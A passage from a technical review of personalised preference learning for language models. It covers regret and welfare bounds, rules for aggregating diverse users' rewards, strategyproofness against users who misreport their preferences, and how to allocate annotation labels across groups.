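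D_max is the largest possible loss in one round, B is the largest size of a centred reward, and N is the number of models needed to approximate the whole set closely. After t rounds, the probability that the fitted model still makes mistakes that cause loss is at most 2N·e^(−ct), and summing this bound over all rounds gives the limit.

The offline theorem assumes that the initial model generated the logged responses. The number of comparisons needed to reach error ε is then proportional to log(1/ε), as with a single reward function. Kang also shows that no method can improve on this dependence if the set contains two models that recommend different responses.

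Kang's lower bound shows that worst-case regret grows at least logarithmically in T if the diversity condition fails. The bound applies to every learner whose sampling probabilities stay within a fixed factor of the initial model's. Based on this result, the paper calls user diversity both necessary and sufficient.

### Whether the diversity condition can fail

Under Kang's other two conditions, the diversity condition can never fail, so the claim that it is necessary is wrong. Suppose two models have the same user weights. Their rewards for user m then differ by ⟨α_m, Δφ⟩, and the mean square of this difference over users is ΔφᵀHΔφ, which is the diversity quantity. If it is zero, the models give every user the same rewards and recommend the same responses, so confusing them does no harm.

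The quantity also cannot approach zero without reaching it. Suppose there were a sequence of pairs of models whose user weights and rewards became ever more alike, while confusing the two models in a pair always caused at least some fixed loss. By compactness, a subsequence of these pairs would converge to a limiting pair. The two models in that pair would have identical rewards, yet confusing them would still cause at least the fixed loss, which is impossible.

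Kang's appendices contain the same result. The proof of the offline theorem shows that compactness and the gap condition alone guarantee a positive Γ, and the paper describes this as "not an additional diversity assumption". Another theorem in the appendix proves that a positive Γ is equivalent to diversity. Together, these results show that diversity always holds under the stated conditions, so the log T lower bound never applies.

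The proof that full-rank weights are sufficient can be changed so that it does not assume full rank. It divides by the smallest eigenvalue of H to bound the error in the representation, then multiplies by the users' weights to get back to an error in rewards. Skipping both steps gives the same conclusion.

The proof of the lower bound uses two models so similar that about log T rounds can't distinguish them. If the users might not be diverse enough, some pairs of models would be similar enough to remain indistinguishable for all T rounds, and the same argument would imply that regret grows in proportion to T.

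The constant-regret result doesn't require diverse users or a separate theory of personalisation. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, also by Kang, proves constant regret for a single reward function, assuming only compactness and a gap. Treating each combination of user and prompt as one prompt turns the personalised problem into that one. The result therefore holds even for one user with a ten-dimensional representation, although H then has rank 1.

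Logarithmic regret can arise when the gap condition fails. Suppose the best response leads the second best by a reward of less than x on about a fraction x of prompts, for small x. After t comparisons, reward errors are of order 1/√t, so the system chooses wrongly on about a fraction 1/√t of prompts and loses about 1/√t on each. The loss in that round is therefore of order 1/t, and the total over T rounds is of order log T. This regret comes from near-ties between responses, which would be present even if all users had the same rewards.

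### What the simulations can test

Kang simulated 10 users with a 10-dimensional representation for 400,000 rounds. Each user had a bank of 100 prompts and 100 possible responses. Kang built the problem so that the best response always led by at least 1.003, with a median lead of 2.2. Kang ran the simulation once for each of three values of η, all on the same problem.

| η | Regret after 200,000 rounds | Regret after 400,000 rounds | Last round with positive regret |
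|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37,805 | 37,805 | 102,781 |
| 1 | 40,630 | 40,902 | 379,720 |
| 2 | 41,351 | 41,362 | 225,496 |

Nearly all the regret came early, as the theory predicts. At η = 1, doubling the number of rounds from 200,000 to 400,000 added 272 to the regret, whereas regret proportional to log T would have grown by about 2,300. The last mistake in that run came near the end, so the run would also fit a large early regret followed by slow logarithmic growth.

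The simulation can't show whether diversity matters, because it includes no run with less diverse users. The shared representation also imposes no restriction in this setup. Five numbers describe each prompt and five describe each response, and the reward is a weighted sum of their 25 products. Ten users' lists of 25 weights always fit within some 10-dimensional subspace. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the learner therefore fits ten separate models, and fitting them doesn't require diverse users.

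Kang's numerical check of diversity has a related weakness, which is that it can give a large value even if the users don't vary at all in one of the directions that matter. The check multiplies the covariance of the users' weights by a matrix built from the closest decisions and takes the trace, which adds up the variation in all directions. The covariance also measures variation around the average user, so the check would give zero for a single user, even though that user's regret is bounded.

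An offline simulation used groups of 10, 50 and 100 users, with 100,000 comparisons in total for each group. A 10-dimensional representation restricts the model when there are 50 or 100 users. The smallest eigenvalue of H rose from 0.12 with 10 users to 22.8 with 100, and the average loss fell roughly exponentially in all three cases. These results support the offline theorem, but the number of users and the data per user changed along with diversity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

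### How the constants grow when diversity is weak

Diversity still affects how long learning takes. In Kang's analysis of pairwise comparisons, the gap in predictive accuracy is between e^(−2B)/4 and 1 times the mean squared difference in rewards. If only a share p of users care about a quality, an error in that quality changes the mean squared difference in proportion to p. Γ then shrinks in proportion to p, and since c depends on Γ², the limit on regret grows at least as fast as 1/p². The limit is therefore at least 400 times as high for a quality that matters to 1% of users as for one that matters to 20%.

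The limit is very large even in easy cases. With B = η = 1 and Γ = 0.01, 1/c is about 28 billion. Even with only two models in the set, the limit falls below the largest possible regret only after about 66 billion rounds. Much of the limit's size comes from the factor e^(−8ηB), which allows for the possibility that the learner rarely samples the most informative responses.

The offline bound omits that factor, so 1/c falls to about 9.3 million. Reducing the target error from 0.1 to 0.001 then adds about 43 million comparisons to a requirement already in the tens of millions. Under a 1/ε² bound, the same reduction would multiply the requirement by 10,000. The logarithmic rate therefore helps mainly when the target error is very small.

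The actual effect of a rare taste on regret is probably much milder than 1/p². In the example with A and B, suppose that a share p of users form a type whose preference can't be learned from other users' choices, and that the system knows who belongs to it. Members of the type appear in a share p of rounds, so learning their preference takes 1/p times as many rounds as it would if every user belonged to the type. But they lose reward only in their own rounds, so their total expected regret is still 2.3 when g = 1. If 200 of 1,000 users belong to the type, each loses about 0.012 on average. A user who is the only member has an expected loss of 2.3.

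## Guarantees for one policy that serves everyone

Even after learning every user's reward function, developers need a rule for choosing between policies that favour different users if the system can give only one response to each prompt. Zhong and colleagues use their error bound for each user to derive bounds for three such rules, and get the same rate for all of them.

### Three welfare functions

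Let V_m(π) be the average reward that user m gets from policy π. The three rules choose the policy with the highest

- mean welfare, (1/M)·Σ_m V_m(π)
- Nash welfare, (Π_m V_m(π))^(1/M), which is the geometric mean
- max-min welfare, min_m V_m(π).

Mean welfare counts a one-unit gain equally whoever receives it, so maximizing it can leave a few users with very poor results. Max-min welfare depends only on the worst-off user. Nash welfare requires every user's value to be positive and depends on proportional gains, so raising one user's value from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as raising another's from 0.5 to 1.

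The mean (α = 1), Nash welfare (the limit as α approaches 0) and max-min (the limit as α goes to minus infinity) all belong to the family ((1/M)·Σ_m V_m^α)^(1/α). Lower values of α give more weight to users who are badly off. Suppose one policy gives two users values of 0.9 and 0.3, and another gives both 0.5. The first policy scores higher under the mean (0.6 against 0.5) and Nash welfare (0.52 against 0.5), but the second scores higher at α = −1 (0.5 against 0.45) and under max-min (0.5 against 0.3).

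Zhong and colleagues give all M users equal weight and call this a normative choice. The choice matters most when each "user" is a stakeholder group and the groups differ in size, because each person in a smaller group then counts for more than each person in a larger one.

### From each user's error to a bound on welfare

The learner is again pessimistic. It scores each policy by its lowest welfare under any combination of plausible user weights, and returns the policy with the highest score. As with a single user, the suboptimality is then at most the difference between the true welfare of the benchmark policy π* and its score.

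Let e_m be the largest possible error in user m's value for π*. It is at most twice the radius of user m's confidence set times that user's coverage coefficient. A separate inequality for each rule turns these errors into an error in welfare:

- The mean is off by at most the average of the e_m.
- The minimum is off by at most the largest e_m.
- The geometric mean is off by at most V_max/V_min times the average of the e_m, where all values lie between V_min and V_max.

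Replacing each average by the largest e_m gives all three rules the bound

SubOpt(π̂) ≲ C* · √((r² + d·r²·log d/M + log(M/δ))/n),

where C* is the largest coverage coefficient of any user. The square root is the per-user error bound for a shared representation. The benchmark π* depends on the rule, so C* can differ between rules even though the rate does not.

One poorly covered user can therefore make the guarantee much weaker. If 999 users have a coverage coefficient of 1 and one has a coefficient of 10, the bound requires 100 times as many comparisons as it would without that user. Similarly, when users supply different amounts of data, n becomes the size of the smallest dataset. This dependence on a single user is hard to avoid under max-min welfare, since the user with little data may be the one who is worst off. For the other two rules, it comes largely from replacing the average with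 the maximum. In the example, the average coverage coefficient is 1.009, while the maximum is 10.

The proof for the mean also doesn't account for users' errors partly canceling. If the estimated values for 100 users have independent errors of about 0.1, their average is off by only about 0.01, but the proof adds up the sizes of the errors as if they all had the same sign. Errors in the shared representation affect everyone and need not cancel. Even so, the equal rates probably reflect the common method of proof more than the difficulty of the three problems.

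Pessimism can also distort max-min welfare. Suppose a policy gives 0.3 to a user with plenty of data and 0.6 to a user with little data, and their uncertainty penalties are 0.1 and 0.5. Subtracting these leaves pessimistic values of 0.2 and 0.1, so the learner protects the second user even though the first is worse off.

### Pareto efficiency and the factor of M

A policy is Pareto efficient if no alternative makes one user better off without making another worse off. The policy with the highest Nash welfare is Pareto efficient because any such alternative would have a larger product of users' values. Zhong and colleagues prove that the learned policy is approximately Pareto efficient, meaning that no alternative can raise one user's value by more than a fraction τ without making another user worse off. Here τ is of the order of M times the suboptimality bound.

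The factor of M appears because each user's value enters Nash welfare with the exponent 1/M. If the best policy's Nash welfare is higher than the learned policy's by a fraction x, an alternative that harms nobody could multiply one user's value by up to (1 + x)^M, which is about 1 + Mx when Mx is small. With 24 users and x = 1%, that user could be missing a gain of 27%. With 1,000 users and the same x, the possible gain is a factor of about 21,000, so the guarantee is useless. To keep τ fixed as users join, the number of comparisons per user must grow like M².

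A sharper proof is unlikely to remove this factor. Doubling the value that a policy gives one user in 1,000 raises Nash welfare by only 0.07%, so a policy can have nearly optimal Nash welfare and still serve that user badly. Mean welfare has the same weakness. A max-min policy need not be Pareto efficient, even with perfect knowledge, because giving two users 0.5 and 0.5 scores the same as giving them 0.5 and 1.

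The guarantee also covers only alternatives that give one fixed response to each prompt. For example, if the only prompt has three responses worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) to two users, neither of the first two is better than the third for both users. But choosing between the first two by coin toss gives each user 0.5 on average, more than the third response does.

### The simulation with 24 users

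Zhong and colleagues also tested Nash welfare in their simulation with 24 users. The problem had three prompts and nine responses, and the users formed three groups of eight. Each group cared about a different hidden quality, and the strength of preference varied by up to 5% within a group. Half the users in each group made n comparisons and half made 2n. The researchers repeated the experiment 100 times at each value of n.

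The joint fit, which had estimated rewards more accurately than separate models, also had the smallest shortfall in Nash welfare at every n. Two pooled models, one weighting every comparison equally and the other weighting every user equally, both kept a substantial shortfall however large n became, so the shortfall was not just due to some users supplying more data. Although the joint policy was trained for Nash welfare, it also beat the pooled policy on mean and max-min welfare.

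This result supports keeping user identities, but the conditions were favourable. Users within a group were nearly identical, and every user compared the ninth response with each of the other eight on every prompt, so the experiment did not test poor coverage. The joint method also used pessimism while the other methods maximised their estimates, so it is hard to tell how much of its advantage came from the shared representation.

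### Combining rewards before choosing a policy

Park and colleagues combine the users' rewards for each response into one number,

Agg_α = (1/α)·log(avg_m e^(αR_m(s,a))),

and then train a policy on it. This is the mean at α = 0, the minimum as α goes to minus infinity and the maximum as α goes to infinity. In the earlier example where half the users rate A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0 and the others reverse this, B always scores 0.5. A and C score 0.38 at α = −1 and 0.62 at α = 1, so the compromise wins only when α is negative.

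The bound has nearly the same form as Park and colleagues' bound for personal policies, with a constant that depends on α. Their lower bound is again of order Λ√(r/n) for coverage coefficients up to Λ. Aggregation preserves the rate because changing every user's reward by at most e changes Agg_α by at most e.

Zhong and colleagues combine users' average values, which can lead to a different policy from combining rewards response by response. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has three available responses, worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) to two users. Taking the minimum reward for each response selects the third response on both prompts, so both users get 0.4. Max-min welfare over average values favours one user on the first prompt and the other on the second, so both get 0.5. Combining rewards response by response is easier to use, because it produces an ordinary reward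 function that standard RLHF can optimise, but it cannot make up for a user's low reward on one prompt with a high reward on another.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the max-min rule when user types are hidden. As Zhong and colleagues describe it, the method learns a mixture of reward models and then trains one policy under the max-min objective. The paper also presents an impossibility result for aligning a policy with diverse users through a single reward model.

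Suppose 90% of users get a reward of 1 from response A and 0 from response B, and the rest get the reverse. As in the earlier examples, a reward model trained on pooled preferences favours A. A policy that maximises this model always chooses A, so the minority gets 0. Choosing between A and B by coin toss would give every user 1/2 on average.

The difficulty comes from fitting one reward to mixed comparisons, not from training on one reward. With the usual penalty for drifting from the initial model, the max-min policy is also the best policy for some weighted average of the types' rewards. In this example, if the initial model gives A and B equally often, the right weights are 1/2 and 1/2, even though the groups make up 90% and 10% of users. Finding those weights requires knowing each type's reward.

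### Whether rewards can be compared between people

All these rules assume that a reward of 0.5 means the same thing for different users. Comparisons do not establish this, because adding a constant to all of a user's rewards leaves that user's comparisons unchanged. The constant does not change how mean welfare ranks policies, since it shifts every policy's score equally, but the other two rules depend on each user's zero point.

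Zhong and colleagues add the same constant C₀ to everyone's rewards, large enough to make all values positive. They acknowledge that different constants can lead to different choices and that their guarantees hold only for the one chosen. Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1 before the constant is added, and that there are two users:

| | User 1 | User 2 | Product with C₀ = 1.5 | Product with C₀ = 3 |
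|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | −0.5 | 2.4 × 1.0 = 2.40 | 3.9 × 2.5 = 9.75 |
| Response B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 | 3.1 × 3.1 = 9.61 |

Nash welfare selects B with the smaller constant and A with the larger one. The switch happens at C₀ = 2.3, and no comparison data could show which side of that line is right. When C₀ is large, Nash welfare is approximately

C₀ + mean − variance/(2C₀),

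where the mean and variance are over users' values before adding C₀. Raising the constant therefore makes inequality count for less, until the rule behaves like mean welfare. It also brings V_max/V_min closer to 1, which tightens the bound. With C₀ = 1.1 that ratio can be as high as 21, and with C₀ = 10 it is at most 1.22. A developer who picked the constant to get a better guarantee would be giving up the protection for badly off users that Nash welfare was meant to provide.

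Using the same C₀ for everyone does not treat users equally either. Adding a fixed vector v to all feature vectors leaves every feature difference, and so every choice probability, unchanged. But it raises user m's rewards by ⟨θ_m, v⟩, an amount that can differ between users. If user 1 has weights (1, 0) and user 2 has weights (0, 1), then v = (0, 1) adds 1 to user 2's rewards and nothing to user 1's. In the table's example, adding 1 to user 2's rewards would switch the max-min choice from B to A. The arbitrary choice of where to centre the features can therefore determine which users the max-min rule protects.

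The scale of rewards is uncertain too. The Bradley–Terry model sets it by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy for a given reward gap. Someone who picks their preferred response 98% of the time then has a reward gap of about 4, while someone who picks it 73% of the time has a gap of about 1. Mean welfare therefore gives the first person's preference about four times the weight. That person may care more, or may have read the responses more carefully. If noise differs between people by an unknown amount, these explanations cannot be distinguished using comparisons alone.

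The next table lists whether changing one user's zero point or scale can alter each rule's choice.

| Rule | Moving one user's zero | Changing one user's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | No effect | Can alter the choice |
| Nash, with no added constant | Can alter the choice | No effect |
| Nash, with C₀ added | Can alter the choice | Can alter the choice |
| Max-min | Can alter the choice | Can alter the choice |
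| Park and colleagues, α ≠ 0 | Can alter the choice | Can alter the choice |
| Nash bargaining | No effect | No effect |

Park and colleagues describe their rule as independent of translation, but when α is not zero, this holds only if every user's rewards shift by the same constant. Comparisons determine each user's rewards only up to an additive constant, which can differ between users.

Nash bargaining avoids both problems by multiplying users' gains over a fallback, Π_m (V_m(π) − u⁰_m), where u⁰_m is what user m gets without an agreement. A shift in one user's rewards cancels in the subtraction, and a change of scale multiplies every policy's score by the same factor. However, somebody has to choose the fallback. Park and colleagues mention a version that uses each user's lowest possible reward, but a language model can nearly always write something worse, so that minimum depends on which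 responses the developers allow. The initial model's responses are a more natural fallback, but if two users want opposite changes to them, no policy gives both a gain. The error bound also gets looser when gains are small, because V_min is then close to zero.

### When preferences form a cycle

Suppose one user ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no response is preferred by a majority to both of the others. One person's choices can also form a cycle, and then no reward function can describe them.

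For such cases Zhong and colleagues use only choice probabilities. For each prompt, let

N(a,b) = avg_m (2·P_m(a beats b) − 1),

which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for an even split. A von Neumann winner is a set of probabilities p for the responses such that Σ_a p(a)·N(a,b) ≥ 0 for every b. It wins at least half its comparisons with any other response. One always exists, and in the cycle above it gives each response with probability 1/3. Nash learning from human feedback, which Gölz and colleagues analyse, aims at the same kind of policy. Its name refers to Nash equilibrium in games and has nothing to do with Nash welfare.

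Under the Bradley–Terry model, this rule agrees with mean welfare when there are two users, but may not when there are more. In the earlier example with reward gaps of 2 and 4, the von Neumann winner is A, although B has the higher mean reward.

The algorithm estimates N from each user's choices, subtracts a margin for uncertainty from every entry and finds the probabilities with the best worst-case result. With K responses and S prompts, no alternative then beats the learned policy by a margin of more than

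ε = 8K·log(4MSK²/δ)·√(C*/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here C* is large if the data seldom contain the comparisons that involve the true winner.

This bound is very loose. With one prompt, three responses, two users, equally frequent pairs and δ = 0.01, C* can be 3, which makes ε 5.8 at n = 4,000. Margins cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing until n reaches about 136,000. Zhong and colleagues simulated a problem of this size and found that the learned policy's shortfall already moved towards zero as n rose from 400 to 4,000. A pooled learner's shortfall did not, because the second user supplied twice as many comparisons and so got twice the weight. Weighting the users equally would have removed that bias, with no need to learn each user's preferences separately.

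The margin for uncertainty on each pair depends on the user who compared it least often. If one user never compared the pair, the margin exceeds 1 and everyone else's answers about it have no effect. The analysis also treats each prompt separately, so it suits a short list of prompts and responses better than a language model, which rarely receives the same prompt twice.

A version of Pareto efficiency holds here too. If everyone prefers a to b, the learned policy outputs b with probability at most √(ε/N(a,b)). With ε = 0.01 and a margin N(a,b) of 0.5, this bound is about 14%. The result requires each user's preferences to be transitive. If every user prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the von Neumann winner outputs B a third of the time, although everyone would rather have A.

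### Users who misreport their preferences

All the bounds above assume that users answer honestly. A user with a personal policy has little reason to answer dishonestly, but one who shares a policy with others may gain by exaggerating their preferences.

In an example from Park and colleagues, users report probabilities for two answers instead of choosing one. The system takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer and rescales the two numbers to sum to 1. One user's honest view is (0.6, 0.4), and everyone else's is (0.2, 0.8). Honest reports produce (1/3, 2/3). If the first user reports (13/15, 2/15) instead, the lowest values are 1/5 and 2/15, which rescale to that user's honest view of (0.6, 0.4), however many people disagree.

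Park and colleagues propose charging users for their influence. The system chooses the outcome p that minimises the total distance Σ_j d(P_j, p) from the reports P_j, and user i pays

c_i = Σ_{j≠i} d(P_j, p) − min_q Σ_{j≠i} d(P_j, q).

The payment is the extra distance that user i's report imposes on everyone else. User i's own distance plus this payment equals the total distance for all users, minus an amount that user i cannot affect. So user i wants to minimize this total, and an honest report does that.

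Suppose three users give the first answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Distance is the KL divergence from a user's view to the outcome, so the outcome is the average of the reported probabilities. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 0.33, and the first user has a distance of 0.148 and a payment of 0.087, for a total cost of 0.24. If this user instead claimed to be certain of the first answer, the average would rise to 0.47 and the user's distance would fall to 0.036, but the payment would rise to 0.310 and the total cost to 0.35.

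The scheme makes honesty the best strategy, but it charges people with minority views more. In this example, the honest dissenter pays more than four times as much as either of the others. The scheme also assumes that everyone trades distance for money at the same rate, which is another comparison between people that the data cannot support. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose such costs through taxes, or that AI companies could include them in annotators' pay.

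Without payments, it is much harder to get users to report honestly. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method strategyproof if no user can gain by misreporting, and they show that neither the mean-welfare version of pessimistic learning nor *MaxMin-RLHF* is strategyproof. In an example for the max-min case, response A has features (1/2, 1/2) and response B has (3/4, 0), while user 1 has weights (1, 0) and user 2 has weights (1/2, 1/2). If both report honestly, the system chooses A, which is worth 1/2 to each. If user 1 instead pretends to dislike the second feature by reporting (1, −1), A appears to be worth nothing to user 1, so the system chooses B, which is worth 3/4 to user 1 and 3/8 to user 2.

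Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one dishonest user destroys nearly all the welfare. This user claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, because the response with that feature also suits them slightly better. The example relies on unequal scales, since the honest users' weights are M − 1 times shorter than the longest the system allows, while the dishonest user reports the longest. If everyone's weights had the same length, the honest majority would outweigh the dishonest user.

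Their main negative result is more general. With M users, every strategyproof method has cases where it achieves at most 1/M of the best possible mean welfare, however much data it has. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that a voting rule with three or more possible outcomes that doesn't use chance can be strategyproof only if one voter always decides. Strategyproof rules that use chance can do little more than pick the deciding voter at random or restrict the choice to two options. Suppose each of ten users has a different favourite response worth 1, and all ten share a second choice worth just under 1. Choosing the shared response gives a mean welfare of nearly 1, while choosing a random user's favourite gives about 0.1, because the other nine users get almost nothing. Payments avoid this limit because they can make lying unprofitable even when the system chooses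 the shared response.

The result covers all possible preferences, so a method can do better if it restricts the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. Their algorithm estimates every user's weights and takes the median for each feature, again with pessimism. A user whose weight on a feature is already above the median cannot raise the median by exaggerating, and understating can only lower it. Estimation error leaves a small incentive to lie, of order κ√(d/n), where κ measures how well the user's data cover every policy, since a lie could push the system towards any of them.

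When users are honest, suboptimality is at most of order √(d/M) + C*·M·√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where M is the number of users and n is the number of comparisons from each. If d = 24 and the coverage coefficient C* and other constants are 1, reducing each term to 0.1 takes 2,400 users and about 14 billion comparisons from each. The factor of M in the second term may be avoidable, because a median moves by no more than the largest individual error.

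The first term has a more serious problem, because the proof assumes that the median of many users' weights approaches their mean. This is true for symmetric distributions but not in general. If 60% of users have a weight of 1 on some feature and 40% have a weight of −4, the median stays at 1 while the mean is −1, however many users there are. The algorithm then gives everyone more of a feature that lowers mean welfare. As with the pooled reward model, the mild preferences of a majority override the much stronger preferences of a minority.

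## Whose preferences the guarantees protect

A bound on suboptimality or regret limits a single number, and a system can satisfy it while serving some users badly. How the bound combines users' losses determines which users those can be.

### What each kind of guarantee permits

In a system with 1,000 users, each of whom can lose at most 1 per response, a theorem might limit the loss to 0.05.

| What is at most 0.05 | What the guarantee still permits |
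|---|---|
| Average loss over users | 50 users lose 1 every time and 950 lose nothing |
| Average loss within each of ten groups of 100 | Five users in every group lose 1 every time |
| Total regret divided by the number of rounds | Users who account for 5% of the rounds lose 1 every time |
| Loss of every user | Nobody loses more than 0.05 |

Lee and colleagues' low-rank bound is of the first kind, and Wang and colleagues' regret bound is of the third. Zhong and colleagues bound every user's estimation error.

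Maximising an average, as with mean welfare, can require neglecting a minority of users. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) shows that switching to a policy that gives a share ε of users Δ less and everyone else Δ more raises the average whenever ε is below one half.

Similarly, in the coffee experiment of Brodkey and colleagues, two methods that learned one policy for the whole population raised average welfare above that of picking a coffee at random, but lowered it for several subgroups. Picking at random therefore had a lower worst-group distortion (1.12) than either method (1.25 and 1.28).

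### Unequal traffic

For types learned separately, the earlier regret bound of about d√T_m over a type's T_m rounds amounts to d/√T_m per encounter. With d = 10, a million rounds and constants ignored:

| Share of rounds | Rounds | Total regret | Average loss per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900,000 | 9,500 | 0.011 |
| 9.9% | 99,000 | 3,100 | 0.032 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 316 | 0.32 |

Members of the rarest type lose 30 times as much per round as members of the most common type, but account for only 2.4% of the total regret. If the system learned nothing about them and incurred a regret of 1 in each of their rounds, total regret would rise from about 12,900 to 13,600. That is still below the general bound for three types, d√(3T), which is about 17,300.

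Running the system for longer reduces everyone's loss but leaves the ratio at 30, because both losses shrink in proportion to 1/√T. The rarest type reaches an average loss of 0.011 only after 900 million rounds. The ratio is larger under the logarithmic bounds for regularised regret. With regret of d²·log T_m, the most common type loses about 0.0015 per encounter and the rarest about 0.69.

### Splitting a fixed number of labels

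Developers who collect comparisons in advance can decide how many come from each group. Let group g make up a share p_g of users, supply n_g of the N comparisons, and have error C/√n_g. The population-weighted error is then

Σ_g p_g·C/√n_g, with Σ_g n_g = N.

At the minimum, moving one label between groups can't help, so an extra label must reduce the sum equally wherever it goes. That reduction is p_g·C/(2n_g^(3/2)), and setting it equal across groups gives

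n_g ∝ p_g^(2/3).

For groups with 90% and 10% of users, ten features, 10,000 labels and C = √10:

| Split | Small group's share of labels | Small group's error | Large group's error | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to population | 10% | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.040 |
| Lowest average error | 19% | 0.073 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| Equal error | 50% | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Proportional sampling is therefore hard to defend here, even if only average error matters. Moving to the 19% split cuts the small group's error by 27% and raises the large group's by 5%. Going further and equalizing the groups' errors does involve a tradeoff, because it raises the average error by 15%.

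In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) prove a more general rule. If a group's error is c_g·n_g^(−a), plus a part that depends only on the total number of labels, the group's best share of the labels is proportional to (p_g·c_g)^(1/(a+1)). For squared error, which falls like 1/n, the exponent is 1/2 and the small group gets 25%. In the five datasets they studied, the fitted values of a ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54. When a is close to zero, extra labels hardly help any group, and the best split is nearly proportional again.

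Equal numbers of labels give equal errors only if the groups are equally hard to learn. If the small group's error is twice the large group's at any given number of labels, minimising the average error gives the small group 27% of the labels, while equalising the errors requires giving it 80%. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on the survey answers of 13 American demographic groups, with equal numbers of training pairs for the groups being compared. Every group's model got better at predicting that group's most common answers. But the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened for all five characteristics, roughly doubling for politics. For politics, gender and marital status, the increase was too large to attribute to the choice of test questions.

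A small pilot can show which group needs more data. Rolf and colleagues fitted error curves to 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres and used them to choose the split that would minimise the worse genre's error. The chosen split had a lower worst-group error than equal or proportional splits, without raising the average error. The same formula doesn't apply if both groups must share one fitted model. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) simulates that case and finds that the best split is near each group's weight in the objective when the groups differ little, and moves towards equal shares as they differ more.

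Often developers can't recruit by group and can only choose between pools of annotators. Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, show that for estimating a population average, n labels are worth

n / Σ_g (q_g²/p_g)

labels from the target population, where q_g is group g's share of the population and p_g is now its share of the labels. If a group makes up 10% of users but 1% of annotators, 10,000 labels are worth 5,500. At 0.1% of annotators, they are worth about 925. Matching the population isn't always best, though. In one of their examples, a clinic whose patients match the population charges $2 per measurement and one with a skewed mix charges $1. Spending $1,000 at the matching clinic buys an effective sample of 500, while the best mixture of the two buys about 529.

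### Choosing whom and what to ask

A learner can also choose its questions as it goes. Brodkey and colleagues compare passive sampling, which draws both responses in a comparison at random, with active sampling, which draws one from the current policy and the other at random. For K responses, the number of comparisons has a factor of K − 1 under active sampling instead of K(K − 1)/2, which is 9 instead of 45 when K = 10.

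The bound still depends on the group's share of users, because better questions make each answer more informative but don't produce more answers from a small group. One example has ten responses, ten groups, δ = 0.01, no drift limit and a million users who make one comparison each. For a group with 10% of those users, the theorem guarantees that no fixed policy beats the learned one within the group by more than 0.30 with active sampling, or 0.69 with passive sampling. For a group with 0.1% of users, both bounds exceed 1, the largest possible margin.

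The choice of annotators affects whose preferences the guarantees protect. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) selects conversations and annotators together to estimate the reward as accurately as possible. Freedman, Svegliato and Wray (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, choose among annotators who differ in rationality, expertise and cost. Both methods aim for accuracy rather than fairness between people with different preferences. If one group answers more consistently or charges less, such a method may direct more questions to it, even though the system understands the other group less well.

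Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, make the distribution of labels an explicit objective. An AI model predicts everyone's choices, and a limited budget pays for human labels that replace some of the predictions. A person's utility U is 1 minus the average squared error of their labels. The algorithm repeatedly buys the label with the largest value of roughly

(expected error removed) × (person's weight) × (U + 0.5)^(ρ−1).

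At ρ = 1, the last factor is constant and the algorithm maximises weighted average utility. At ρ = −5, a person with utility 0.77 counts about 1.8 times as much as one with 0.90.

Ding and colleagues prove that maximising the unweighted average utility can leave a group badly served even when the budget could have met every group's needs. For example, two equal groups might start with utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, with enough money to label all of one group's comparisons and raise its utility to 1. Labelling the second group gives the higher average, 0.8 rather than 0.75. But if the first group needs perfect labels and the second needs a utility of only 0.5, labelling the first would satisfy both.

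In Ding and colleagues' experiments on simulated people, doubling the weight of a designated 10% at ρ = 1 directed more than a third of the human labels to that group. The group's utility rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, while average utility and the utility of the worst-served tenth fell. Combining the doubled weight with ρ = −5 raised the group's utility by about 4 points over equal weights at ρ = 1 and lowered the average by at most 0.2 points. But the choice of weights barely affected the models trained on these labels. On the two collections where they tested this, the results for four settings differed by at most 0.13 points on any measure. Whether a group gets a good model therefore has to be tested separately from whether it gets accurate labels.

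### Training for the worst group

Developers can still change how much each group counts in training when the data are fixed. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds the user's group to the prompt and minimises the largest DPO loss of any group. Its algorithm draws a comparison, raises the weight of that comparison's group by more when the loss is larger, and then updates the policy in proportion to that weight. Groups whose preferences the policy has predicted badly so far therefore have more influence on it.

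After S training steps, the expected worst-group loss is provably within order 1/√S of the lowest achievable, provided the loss is convex and bounded, as it is when training changes only a model's last layer. This optimisation guarantee covers the loss on comparisons already collected, and more training steps provide no new information about what a group wants. With ten features and constants set to 1, the statistical error is still about 0.03 for a group with 9,000 comparisons and 0.32 for one with 100.

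Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a 2-billion-parameter model. It reduced the loss for the country where the model did worst and narrowed the gap between countries. They note that it offers little advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn. In the image-classification tests by Rolf and colleagues, worst-group training helped most when one group had very few examples, but a well-balanced dataset helped more.

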